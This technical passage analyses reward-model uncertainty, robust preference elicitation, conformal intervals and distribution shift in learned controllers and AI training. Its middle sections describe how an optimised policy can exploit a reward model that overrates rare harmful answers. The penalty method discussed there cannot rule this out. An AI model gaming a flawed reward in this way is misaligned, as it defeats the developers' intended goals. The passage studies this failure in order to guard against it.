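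An earlier method limits the number of wrong answers, as the relaxed intersection does for sensor outliers. Vayanos and colleagues consider it too cautious because it treats a near-tie and an absurd choice alike. The limit can also have to be very large. With 20 comparisons at a gap of 1, a developer who wants to be 95% sure of keeping the true weights must allow for nine wrong answers, so any weights that agree with at least 11 of the 20 answers stay in the set.

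Vayanos and colleagues suggest setting the budget by assuming that a normally distributed shock with standard deviation σ affects the value of each option:

$$\Gamma = 2\sigma\sqrt{K}\;\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(2p - 1)$$

The inverse error function, erf⁻¹, converts the desired probability p into a number of standard deviations, which makes the guarantee probabilistic again. With σ = 0.1, p = 90% and ten questions, the budget is 0.57.

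The formula is also less reliable for large data sets, because it limits a sum in which positive and negative shocks cancel, while the slacks are never negative and so can't cancel. Suppose the shocks are independent and every true reward gap is 0.1. The set then contains the true weights about 98% of the time after ten answers, which is above the guaranteed rate, but only about 10% of the time after 100. This happens because the total slack required grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the budget grows only with the square root of that number. The method was designed for surveys of about ten questions, where this does no harm. Developers who train a reward model on thousands of comparisons would need a different formula.

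### Do the robust questions help?

Vayanos and colleagues choose each question to allow the best guaranteed final recommendation even if the person gives the least helpful answer. This differs from just shrinking the set of possible weights, since some uncertainty about the weights doesn't affect which policy is best.

Vayanos and colleagues also prove that questions sometimes can't improve the guarantee. Suppose one ride scores (1, 0), another scores (0, 1), and the taxi service can offer any mixture of the two. An even mixture earns 0.5 whatever w is. If the passenger's answers leave w = 0.5 possible, as they may in the worst case, no ride or mixture can guarantee more than 0.5. The same holds whenever the available recommendations form a convex set, so the paper focuses on choices from a list of separate options.

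They tested the method on 50 simulated people per data set, choosing each question after seeing the previous answers. The table shows results for ten questions. Guaranteed utility is scaled so that 0 is what a recommendation could guarantee without questions and 1 is what it could guarantee with full knowledge of the weights. A rank of 1 means the person received their favourite option.

| Method | Lowest guaranteed utility | Worst true rank | Average true rank |
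|---|---|---|---|
| Robust questions | 0.91 | 13.9 | 4.3 |
| Random questions | 0.54 | 25.4 | 7.1 |
| Probabilistic ellipsoid method | 0.50 | 19.4 | 4.0 |

The robust method gave much better guarantees and protected the worst-served person better. But the probabilistic method gave people slightly better recommendations on average.

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tried the method on online workers. Participants compared policies for allocating critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. There were 25 policies, each with 16 features such as life-years saved and survival rates by age group. Each person answered ten robust questions and ten random ones, in either order, with unrelated puzzles in between. They then chose between the two policies recommended based on their answers.

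Johnston and colleagues recruited 250 people and analysed the answers of 193. Of the 155 who had a preference in the final question, 94 chose the policy from the robust questions and 61 chose the policy from the random questions. The average guaranteed utility was 0.60 for the robust questions and 0.52 for the random ones.

This is good evidence that the robust questions are more useful than random ones. It doesn't show how often the sets contained people's true weights, because nobody can observe those. Johnston and colleagues set σ to 0.1, higher than in the earlier simulations, and acknowledge that they couldn't check that value for the same reason. An engineer can check a sensor against a more accurate one, but has no more accurate way to measure a person's values.

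### From linear rewards to neural networks

All the sets so far assume that the reward is linear in known features, but this assumption can still allow for nonlinear relationships. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, apply the polytope approach to people's attitudes to financial risk, which are not linear. They describe each curve as a series of straight segments whose unknown increments enter the model linearly. The pendulum model was also linear in its unknowns, because its sine function was known.

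A similar step works for a neural reward model, whose earlier layers turn a prompt and an answer into a list of features. If the developer freezes those layers and learns only the linear head, each comparison again gives a half-space. Brown and colleagues mention this way to extend their tests to learned features.

The number of unknowns is now a serious obstacle. A head may have 4,096 weights, which makes the d³ in Xu and Li's theorem about 69 billion. With fewer than 4,096 comparisons, the data leave at least one direction unconstrained, and the feasible set stays as wide in that direction as the developer's initial guess. The true reward must also be linear in the frozen features. If the network doesn't represent something people care about, there is no true head for the feasible set to contain.

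The probabilistic approach handles human mistakes better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a wrong answer is evidence about the size of the reward gap, so a developer can build a confidence interval for the gap from the share of wrong answers. If people repeatedly compare two examples whose true reward gap is 1, a standard 95% interval has a half-width of about 0.44 after 100 independent answers and about 0.044 after 10,000. Treating each answer as a hard half-space constraint would almost certainly have excluded the true reward long before then.

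With many features, the interval becomes an ellipsoid around the fitted head, as it does for least squares. Clear-cut comparisons narrow the interval slowly. If the true gap is 5, wrong answers are so rare that the half-width is typically still about 2.4 after 100 answers. The ellipsoid contains the true head only with a stated probability, and that guarantee holds only if people choose as the model assumes. A shared bias towards long answers would skew the fit, as the steady wind skewed the least-squares fit.

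SignCert-PO, a method from 2026, uses a certified radius for a linear head. The general idea is to ask how far the head's weights can move before a conclusion based on its scores changes. Suppose the fitted head is θ and the features of two answers differ by v. The head prefers the first answer if θᵀv is positive, and the smallest change to θ that could reverse this preference has size

$$\text{radius} = \frac{|\theta^\top v|}{\|v\|}$$

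If θ = (2, 1) and v = (0.3, −0.4), the score gap is 0.2 and the radius is 0.4. If v = (0.4, 0.3), the gap is 1.1 and the radius is 2.2. A developer could let the policy learn more from the second comparison, because its result holds over a much larger set of heads. This may help keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model during training.

However, the size of the set in SignCert-PO is chosen rather than derived from a noise bound. The result is therefore a perturbation certificate, like a proof that a controller tolerates sensor errors of up to 0.1. It shows that every head within 0.4 of the fitted one would give the same preference, but not that the true head is that close. A confidence ellipsoid could bound the true head's distance from the fitted one, but only with a stated probability.

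### Conformal intervals for human feedback

A developer can also add conformal prediction to a finished reward model of any size, as long as the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. If people give ratings, the interval covers the next person's rating, not the reward the rating is supposed to measure.

If annotators always overrate confident answers, the reward model can learn to overrate them too, and its intervals will still cover the annotators' ratings at the guaranteed rate.

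For comparisons, the method gives a set of possible answers, which can be "A", "B" or "either". People choose inconsistently, which limits how often the set can be narrowed to one option. If every pair has a reward gap of 1, even a perfect reward model can predict a person's choice only 73% of the time. To reach 90% coverage, it must return "either" for at least 63% of pairs. Better training can't reduce this figure, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the inconsistency in people's choices.

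No published work appears to derive a hard feasible set for all the weights of a neural reward model. Xu and Li list neural versions of their problem as future research. Anyone who tried would have to deal with scattered, curved weight sets, which also make neural models of machines difficult, and with the lack of a noise bound for human choices.

### When people want different things

Every guarantee for a reward model assumes that a true reward function exists for the set to contain. This makes sense for one person with stable preferences, but developers usually combine answers from many people.

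Suppose two passengers answer the taxi questions perfectly. One has w = 0.2 and prefers ride B to A and ride D to C. The other has w = 0.8 and prefers A to B and C to D. Together, their answers require w to be at most 1/3 and at least 2/3, so the feasible set is empty, which in this case is a useful warning.

Adding slack hides the warning, because a real disagreement between the passengers is then counted as a mistake. With an inconsistency budget of 1, the combined set runs from 1/3 to 2/3. This range is fairly narrow and looks like a reasonable estimate, but it contains neither passenger's weights.

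A pooled Bradley–Terry model has a similar problem. If 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, the fitted reward gap is about 0.41 in favour of A. The gap is the same whether the minority slightly prefers B or would be seriously harmed by A. Collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise, but it still doesn't match any individual's reward function.

In the trial by Johnston and colleagues, 128 of the 193 participants gave a sequence of answers to the robust questions that nobody else gave. The researchers take this as a sign of diverse preferences, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because inconsistency alone would produce many different sequences. If each answer had a 27% chance of being wrong, a person would get all ten right only about 4% of the time. The participants also favoured a wide range of policies in the final question, which is some further evidence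 of disagreement.

One solution is to build a separate set for each person, as Vayanos and colleagues and Johnston and colleagues do. Each set then only has to contain one person's reward function, but each person can answer only a few questions. Another is to build one set that contains everybody's reward function and judge each policy by its worst reward over that set. This set can never become narrower than the real differences between people, however much data the developer collects. It also means that the most dissatisfied person determines how each policy is judged. A developer could instead aim for the average of people's rewards, but would first have to decide how to compare one person's gain with another's loss, which a bound on the noise can't determine.

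## What distribution shift does to each guarantee

A certificate covers the conditions under which the data was gathered, and sceptics argue that optimisation takes the policy outside those conditions almost by design. If a reward model overrates some unusual behaviour, training moves the policy towards it, however rare it was in the data. A reward model can therefore be accurate on its own data and still produce a bad policy.

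### Low average error, high regret

Suppose an assistant can give an ordinary answer, with a true reward of 6, or a rare one, with a true reward of −3.9. The reward model scores the ordinary answer correctly but overrates the rare one by 10, which gives it a score of 6.1. The rare answer makes up 0.1% of the data, so the mistake adds only 0.01 to the average error. But a policy that maximises the score always gives the rare answer, and its true reward is 9.9 lower than if it gave the ordinary one.

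Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model whose average error on it is at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L. They express the error as a fraction of the range of true rewards, and scale regret so that the best possible policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1.

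Their first result favours reward learning. If every action in every state has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. It is enough that

$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range } J}{\text{range } R}\cdot \min D \cdot L$$

Here γ is the discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less. Range J is the gap between the best and worst total reward that any policy can earn, and range R is the same gap for a single step. Min D is the share of the data that comes from the rarest combination of state and action. The factors before min D multiply to at most 0.71. With a million combinations, the rarest makes up at most a millionth of the data, so keeping regret below 0.1 would require an average error below about 0.00000007. A better proof could raise this limit by at most a factor of √2, as Lukas Fluri explains in a summary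 of the paper.

The other results fix ε in advance. A data distribution is then unsafe if there is a policy with regret of at least L whose behaviour makes up less than ε of the data. In some settings, every distribution is unsafe. Suppose ε is 0.01 and there are 100 bad policies, no two of which take the same action in the same state. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one makes up 1% or less, and a reward model can overrate it with little increase in its average error. Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that could phrase a harmful answer in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some of these styles will be very rare in any training set.

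Developers usually restrain the policy during training. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard approach, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. With a penalty of weight τ, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends on its score:

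$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{\hat r(a)/\tau}$$

The penalty helps in the example. If τ = 1 and the reference policy gives the rare answer 0.1% of the time, the new policy gives it 0.11% of the time. But if the model overrated the rare answer by 16.8 instead of 10, the new policy would give it half the time, and the average error would still be only 0.017. If the reference policy gave the answer one time in a million, overrating it by 23.7 would have the same effect and add only 0.00002 to the average error. The required overrating grows only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity, so the penalty can't rule out the mismatch. Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this for reward models learned from comparisons, which applies whenever each prompt has a bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

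These theorems show that a harmful reward model can exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues ran experiments in simple simulated environments and found that learned reward models could fail when reused to train new policies from scratch. The severity of the failures appeared to depend on the design of the reward model and the data.

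### What a uniform bound guarantees

The sceptics' argument works against average error. Suppose instead that the reward model is never wrong by more than e on anything a policy can reach. Write J for a policy's average true reward per step and Ĵ for its average score. If π* is the best policy and π̂ is the one with the highest score, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)]}_{\le\, e} + \underbrace{[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)]}_{\le\, 0} + \underbrace{[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)]}_{\le\, e} \;\le\; 2e$$

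The model's score can be at most e too low for the best policy and at most e too high for the chosen one, and the chosen policy scores at least as high as the best one. Regret is therefore at most 2e per step, however hard the developer optimises. No smaller limit is possible, because if two answers have true rewards of 1 and 0 and the model scores both at 0.5, then e is 0.5 and the policy may lose 1 per step.

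An uncertainty set can supply the error bound e. If the set contains the true reward function and limits each reachable action's reward to an interval no wider than w, the midpoints of these intervals are wrong by at most w/2, so regret is at most w. A set that stays valid and narrow in every situation the policy reaches would answer the sceptics. Whether a set stays valid and narrow depends on what has changed since data collection.

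The inputs may be new while the system stays the same, as when a drone flies faster than it did in its tests. The system may change, as when a propeller wears, or the noise may grow, as when the wind gets stronger. The policy may also cause the shift, by steering into unfamiliar states or by changing how people and other machines behave.

| Guarantee | New inputs | Changed system or larger noise | Shift caused by the policy |
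|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible set for parameters | Valid if the formula still holds, but may be wide | Can fail without warning | Valid if the policy brings only new inputs |
| Lipschitz or kernel bound | Valid if the assumed limit still holds, but widens | Can fail without warning | Valid if the policy brings only new inputs |
| Confidence ellipsoid | Same as the feasible set, with a stated probability | Can fail without warning | Valid if the policy brings only new inputs and the ellipsoid allows for inputs chosen from past data |
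| Conformal interval | Coverage can fall | Coverage can fall | Coverage can fall |

### New inputs

If the formula is right, its parameters are the same for every input, so a valid set for them stays valid when the inputs shift, though its predictions may be wide. Suppose a machine's output is θ₁ times its speed plus θ₂ times its load, and speed and load were always equal in the data. The readings limit θ₁ + θ₂ to between 1.9 and 2.1, and the engineer knows in advance that each parameter is between 0 and 2. With speed and load both at 1, the output is between 1.9 and 2.1. With a speed of 1 and no load, it could be anything from 0 to 2 because speed and load never varied separately in the data, but the engineer can calculate this range before running the machine.

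There is no such warning if the formula is wrong. In the earlier pendulum example, which approximated a torque of sin(x) by θx, the correct noise bound for angles up to 0.5 radians gives a feasible set for θ from about 0.88 to 1.04. At 1.5 radians, this set predicts a torque between 1.32 and 1.56, but the true torque is 1.00. Schoellig and colleagues describe a similar problem with Bayesian linear regression, a probabilistic method that becomes overconfident if the engineer chooses the wrong functions for the formula.

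Lipschitz and kernel bounds widen away from the data, as the intervals at x = 3 did. A wide interval can therefore be some warning that an input is unfamiliar, if the assumed limit still holds there.

Conformal intervals can stay the same width under distribution shift, because their width comes from past errors. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event.

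Coverage can fall by the full total variation distance. The drone interval described earlier had 90% coverage because it missed on every gusty flight and no others, and 10% of the flights were gusty. At a site where half the flights are gusty, the total variation distance is 0.4 and coverage falls to 50%. Engineers rarely know this distance, because it is impractical to estimate without the probability densities.

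The full distance can also overstate the loss of coverage. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that only shifts in the model's errors matter. If the drone's new site differs only in ways that don't affect the model's errors, coverage stays the same. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the share of errors below each size. Suppose the calibration errors and the new errors are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the engineer rounds only the calibration errors to two decimals. The total variation distance is then 1, the largest possible, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is only 0.005.

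An engineer who knows how the inputs have changed can correct for the change by reweighting the calibration errors. At the new site, gusts are five times as common as before, so each gust error gets a weight of 5 and each calm error a weight of 0.56. To reach 90% coverage overall, the new interval has to cover 80% of the gusts. Barber and colleagues point out that this method requires accurate weights and an unchanged relationship between inputs and outputs. The calibration flights must also have included some gusts, because otherwise there are no gust errors to reweight.

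### A changed system or larger noise

Every guarantee in the table can fail if the system's parameters or the noise bound change unnoticed. A feasible set only shrinks, so it can't recover by itself.

The remedy is to let the set grow between measurements. If θ can change by at most r per step, the engineer extends both ends of the interval by r before each new reading, then removes the values that the reading rules out. The one-line proof of validity still works because the new θ is within r of the old one.

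However, a set that allows θ to change eventually stops shrinking. If x is always 1, the noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and θ stays constant, the average width settles at about √(2πr), which is about 0.08 for r = 0.001. A set computed for a constant θ is narrower than that after 25 readings and continues to shrink.

Several controllers use this idea. *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems* (2017) updates a set of feasible values for all the parameters of a changing linear system. In *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty*, Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues (2019) keep a linear system within its limits despite an unknown offset that drifts no faster than a known rate. *Safe On-Orbit Dislodging of Deployable Structures via Robust Adaptive MPC* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a spacecraft that services another. Its controller keeps only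 the parameter values consistent with a window of recent measurements, and predicts how their bounds will change during its plan.

These methods must assume a limit on how fast the system changes, and the data can't prove that assumption either. Bearing wear may be slow enough to stay within the limit, but a cracked propeller changes the system in one step.

An empty feasible set can serve as an alarm for sudden changes, since it proves that an assumption has failed. Suppose the upper end of the set is 0.01 above θ when θ suddenly rises by 0.3. The set no longer contains θ, and with the same uniform noise, each new reading has a 29% chance of emptying it, so the alarm takes three or four readings on average. If θ rises by only 0.05, it takes about 25. Until the alarm is triggered, the controller relies on a set that excludes the true θ. Some changes never trigger it. In the machine example,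 if θ₁ rose by 0.3 and θ₂ fell by 0.3, the readings would look the same as long as speed and load stayed equal.

Barber and colleagues adapt conformal prediction to gradual change by giving recent errors more weight. If the data points are independent, the loss of coverage is at most

$$\frac{2\sum_i w_i\, d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}$$

where w_i is the weight of calibration point i and d_i is the total variation distance between its distribution and the new one. Suppose the distribution moves by 0.0001 with every reading. With 1,000 equally weighted readings, coverage could fall by up to 10 percentage points. If each reading counts 1% less than the one after it, the limit is about 2 points. The drawback is that the old readings then count for so little that the method can't give a finite interval for a failure rate below 1%.

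In a test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while that of weighted intervals stayed close to it. The engineer has to choose the weights without looking at the data, and the guarantee is useful only if the distribution changes slowly.

The adaptive method described earlier, which recalibrates a safety filter after each miss, needs no limit on how fast the distribution changes. But it guarantees only a long-run average, so its misses can cluster, for instance just after a storm begins. AdaptNC, a more recent method, also guarantees only a long-run average, according to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

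### Small errors and unfamiliar states

A controller can cause distribution shift even if nothing else changes. Suppose the next state is 0.9x + u, and an expert chooses u = −0.5x, which keeps every recorded state within 0.001 of zero. A network trained on these recordings learns u = 0.3x instead. Its error on the data is at most 0.0008, but each step now multiplies the state by 1.2. Starting from 0.001, the state exceeds 1 after 38 steps, which is over a thousand times larger than any state in the data. With no control at all (u = 0), the state would have shrunk toward zero.

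In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study smooth systems that are stable both by themselves and under the expert's control. They prove that, even in these favourable conditions, there are systems for which a smooth, deterministic network that chooses each action from the current state makes errors in use that exceed its training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

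The proof uses two systems that the expert's data can't distinguish. The right control for one destabilises the other, so a network that imitates the expert well will fail on at least one. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually worked better than any learned policy. If the system can be unstable without control, no method that learns only from the expert's data can always avoid the exponential growth.

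There are ways around these results. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary imitation works if the expert's data are spread out enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that need no further help from the expert after data collection. If the system is stable by itself, the network can choose several actions at once and carry them out without reacting to the state in between, which gives deviations time to fade. Otherwise, the engineer can add noise to the expert's actions while recording, so the data show how the expert recovers. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as more complex methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

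These remedies limit the average error along a path but don't certify that the controller stays within its limits. That requires a uniform error bound, as it does with reward models. The earlier method for copying a predictive controller has one because its tube allows for the network's largest error, which keeps the state in the region where the bound holds.

### When others react to the policy

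A new policy can also change how other people and machines behave. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift. For example, an engineer might record how pedestrians move around a car, calculate a safety margin from the recordings and give it to the car's planner. The car then drives differently, which changes how the pedestrians walk, so the recordings no longer describe them.

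The paper's method searches for a margin at which the behaviour stops changing. This helps once the car has reached that point, but convergence alone doesn't guarantee coverage after each update before then.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for a guarantee after every update. They repeat the following steps:

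1. They run the current policy many times and record how far the pedestrian strays from the predicted path.
2. They use conformal prediction to find a radius, q, that covers enough of these deviations.
3. They add an offset for the largest change that the next policy could cause in the pedestrian's path.
4. They plan the next policy with the larger radius.

The offset depends on how strongly the pedestrian can react. If changing the car's inputs by d can shift the pedestrian's path by at most βd, the new radius must be at least q + βd.

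The test used a simulated car and pedestrian, a 90% coverage target, and 1,000 runs per update. Two methods that never recalibrated used a radius of about 0.54, and the resulting tube almost never contained the pedestrian's whole path. A method that recalibrated but left out the offset also fell to near-zero coverage at first, then recovered once the radius settled. With the offset included, the radius settled at about 0.78 and the method maintained the target coverage throughout.

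A second test used one drone flying among five others. The initial radius was 8 metres, and the radius estimated to be sufficient from the first recordings was 1.31 metres. Because of the offset, the method reduced the radius only to 3.82 metres at first, and to about 1 metre after a few more updates. But this test doesn't show that the offset was necessary. The other drones could already avoid collisions and barely changed their behaviour, so all the methods avoided every collision. The test also used a reaction strength of 0.6, while the convergence theorem requires a value below 1/3.

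The guarantee requires a safe starting policy and a correct limit on reactions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest that an engineer could estimate this limit from data, but the estimate would have the same weakness as any other slope limit learned from data. Real pedestrians may also react abruptly, for example by stepping back onto the kerb.

Newer papers use similar offsets. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies one to controllers that respond to the state at every moment, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* applies one to teams of machines that share the calibration work.

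### Choosing cautiously and staying near the data

A developer with a valid set of reward functions can protect a policy from its own optimisation by being pessimistic, as in the earlier choice between policies A and B. If J_low is a policy's lowest average reward over the set, and π_p is the policy for which this is highest, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_p) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - J_{\text{low}}(\pi_p) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - J_{\text{low}}(\pi^*)$$

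The loss is therefore at most the width of the interval for the best policy. The set only has to be narrow on what the best policy reaches, whereas the 2e bound requires accuracy on everything that a policy can reach. Suppose the set puts the ordinary answer's reward between 5.5 and 6.5 and the rare answer's between −10 and 12. A pessimistic developer chooses the ordinary answer. If the rare answer is worth 12, the developer will miss it and learn nothing about it.

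Pessimism works for any policy the developer considers, because the set constrains the reward function, not typical behaviour. A conformal interval can't replace this set. If each of 1,000 possible answers has an interval with a 10% chance of missing its true reward, about 100 intervals will miss, and a policy that maximises the lower limit will tend to pick an answer whose interval is too high.

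Most practical methods instead penalise unfamiliar behaviour or limit how far the policy may move from a trusted one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, point out that developers usually have to find the right penalty or limit by trial and error. They propose to calculate it from a stated tolerance for failures. Their method starts with a safe policy, π₀, and an optimised but untested one, π₁, and combines them using a cap, β:

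$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a) \propto \min\big(\pi_1(a),\; \beta\, \pi_0(a)\big)$$

Suppose the safe policy gives the harmful rare answer 0.1% of the time and the optimised policy gives it 99% of the time. The combined policy gives it 9% of the time with β = 1 and 1% of the time with β = 0.1. With β = 0.01, the rate falls back to the safe policy's 0.1%. If the developer tolerates a failure rate of 5%, the right cap is β of about 0.53.

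To find the cap without knowing which answers are harmful, the method starts with a low β and raises it gradually. At each value, it reweights the safe policy's recorded failures to estimate the combined policy's failure rate. It stops before this estimate, plus an allowance for the next unknown case, exceeds the tolerance. The weights are usually the weak point of reweighted conformal methods, but they are easier to obtain here because the developer has both policies and can calculate how likely each is to give any answer. The exact weights still take too long to compute after several rounds of training, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

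In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic version of biomolecule design. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for a valid sequence. The cap let the developer control this share, and moderate control slightly improved the best design found because the model wasted fewer attempts. However, the settings that improved results tolerated failure rates above 60%, far too high for a safety limit. In another experiment, on choosing which data to collect, the method kept violations to a target of 20%.

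The theorem also allows the failure rate to exceed the tolerance by an amount that depends on how much the cap would change if one calibration case were different. The guarantee holds on average over all prompts, so failures may be concentrated in a few. It covers changes in the policy but not in the mix of prompts, so the developer may have to recalibrate when users start asking different questions.
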